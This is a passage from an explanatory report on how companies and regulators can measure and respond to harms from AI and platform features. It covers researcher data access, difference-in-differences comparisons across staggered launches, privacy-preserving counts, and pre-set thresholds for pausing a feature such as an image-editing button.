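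X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026, according to Bundesnetzagentur (2026). In July the Commission accepted X's plan to offer free access, screen applications faster and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The European Board had judged the plan insufficient overall because its audit measures were weak. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan.

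A platform can approve a researcher's application for data access and still provide poor data. TikTok approves about three quarters of the applications it receives, while about three quarters of applications to X fail (Bruns). But Goanta and Iamnitchi call TikTok's research API "mysteriously incomplete and buggy", and the European Commission preliminarily found both TikTok and Meta in breach of their duty to share public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

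### Why a rise after launch proves little

Suppose an assistant gets a more human voice, and over the next six months the share of users with signs of suicidal planning rises from 0.13% to 0.19%. The voice could be the cause, but so could a change in the audience. If 0.4% of teenage users and 0.1% of adults show such signs, an increase in teenagers from 10% to 30% of the audience would produce the same rise, with nobody at greater risk than before. The company can check for this by comparing rates within each age group. It is harder to separate the effect of the voice from that of exam season, a celebrity's suicide or a classifier update in the same months, because once everyone has the feature, there is no group without it to compare against.

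A long series of measurements from before the launch helps somewhat. If the share had already been rising by 0.01 percentage points a month, the old trend would account for the whole increase. A sudden jump in the week of the launch would be much stronger evidence that the voice was responsible, especially if the jump disappeared when the company withdrew the feature. A feature could still have caused a change that persists after it is withdrawn, since the political effects of X's algorithm did not reverse when Gauthier and colleagues switched people back to a chronological feed. Slow harms may never produce a jump. If people gradually stop trusting doctors over five years, a weekly chart won't show which feature was responsible.

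Companies often launch in some countries before others, so the later countries can serve as a comparison group without a formal experiment. In an invented example, users report in a monthly survey whether they have received harassing images.

| | January–February | March–August | September–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, launch in March | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Country B, launch in September | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

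In country A, harassment rose by 0.6 percentage points after the launch. It also rose by 0.3 points in country B, which didn't have the feature yet, so the estimated effect is the remaining 0.3 points. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. When the feature later launched in B, harassment rose by 0.4 points there and 0.1 in A, which again gives an estimate of 0.3. An unrelated scandal could explain the larger rise in one country, but explaining both would require a scandal in each country around the time of its launch.

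The method assumes that the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can make this more plausible by showing that the countries moved together for a year or more before the first launch, but they can't prove it. The second comparison also assumes that the effect in A had stopped growing. If A's extra 0.1 points came from the feature, the effect in B was 0.4 points. Two countries are very few, so analysts should look for the same pattern in ten or twenty. Companies also choose where to launch first, and may pick countries where the law is weakest or the filters work best in the local language.

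Meta began using AI chats to personalise feeds on 16 December 2025 in most regions but not in the UK, so someone with data from both countries could compare how much betting content people in Britain and Australia saw before and after that date. Safety measures can be studied in the same way. Meta has agreed to default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers, subject to court approval, and the UK government expects similar protections in the UK (Boutopoulou). If they arrive later in Britain, British teenagers could serve as the comparison group in the meantime.

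### Speed and privacy

Monitoring is often too slow for irreversible harms. Grok was making about 490,000 images a day in early January 2026, so a weekly chart would have appeared after about 3.4 million images. Automated flags can give an hourly warning, but most flags for a rare harm are false. Surveys are more informative but take weeks, and medical records take longer. Slow evidence is acceptable for a feature whose mistakes the company can correct, such as a ranker that shows too many diet videos. It is a poor basis for releasing an image tool, because copies of a picture can stay on classmates' phones after X deletes it.

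Better monitoring can also mean more surveillance. To count suicidal users, software has to examine everyone's conversations, and the results are in effect a list of people with mental health problems. Linking them to hospital records would come closer to measuring outcomes but would make a leak far more harmful. A company can reduce the danger by analysing a small sample, deleting the labels, keeping only the totals and adding random noise to a count before publishing it. Noise with a standard deviation of 50 hardly alters a count of 1.2 million people, but it makes a count of 30 in a small country unreliable. The noise therefore gives small groups privacy but also makes them harder to protect from harm.

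Surveys can protect respondents' privacy with a coin toss. Each respondent tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it comes up heads, and answers truthfully if it comes up tails. Nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin or from a truthful answer. If 53% say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 3 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 6%. With 10,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if everyone had answered directly and honestly.

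### A rule for withdrawing a feature

Monitoring can reveal a problem for years without any consequence. In its preliminary case on scam ads, the Commission says Meta identified the risk, which then stayed largely unchanged through its first four annual assessments, though Meta can still contest this. Without a legal threshold for action, a platform can report the same problem in each new assessment.

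A company can avoid this by deciding before launch what would make it stop. For example, before releasing a button that edits other people's photographs, it might spend two months measuring how often users already see sexualised pictures of real people. It would then set the definitions and thresholds, plan to withhold the button from a randomly chosen group of users, and give these measurements and plans to regulators with its ad hoc assessment.

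| Indicator | Checked | Pause the button if |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised pictures of real people in 100,000 random viewings | Daily | Reviewers find 20 or more |
| Sexual images of children made with the button | Continuously | Reviewers confirm one |
| People who say someone altered their photograph to humiliate them | Monthly survey | The share is 0.5 points above the baseline |
| Women who stop posting photographs | Quarterly, against the holdout group | The increase exceeds a limit set before launch |

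If the baseline is one sexualised picture in 10,000 viewings, reviewers should find about 10 a day. Chance alone would cause a false alarm, with 20 or more found in a day, about once in 290 days. If the true rate doubled, the rule would have a 53% chance of stopping the button on any given day and would probably do so within two days. If it tripled, the chance on the first day would be 98%. At ten seconds per viewing, the check takes about 280 hours of work a day, which is a lot for a start-up but not for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

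With fixed indicators, the company may reduce what it counts and leave the abuse in place. In Grok's edits, for example, leotards kept appearing after bikinis stopped. Some reviewers should therefore look at random outputs without a list of categories and describe anything that seems wrong. The holdout group is imperfect too, because other users' access to the model can affect people in it, so the plan also needs the baseline and, if possible, a staggered launch.

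The plan should name who can pause the button and what evidence they need to restart it. The pause should be automatic when a threshold is crossed, so that nobody has to argue for it against the launch team.

Withdrawing a feature can harm people who depend on it. Some of the people who show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, for example, could be distressed if it suddenly disappeared. With an assistant, the company might therefore start by returning to the previous model, or by blocking one kind of conversation while keeping crisis lines on the screen. It can switch off an image button without this caution.
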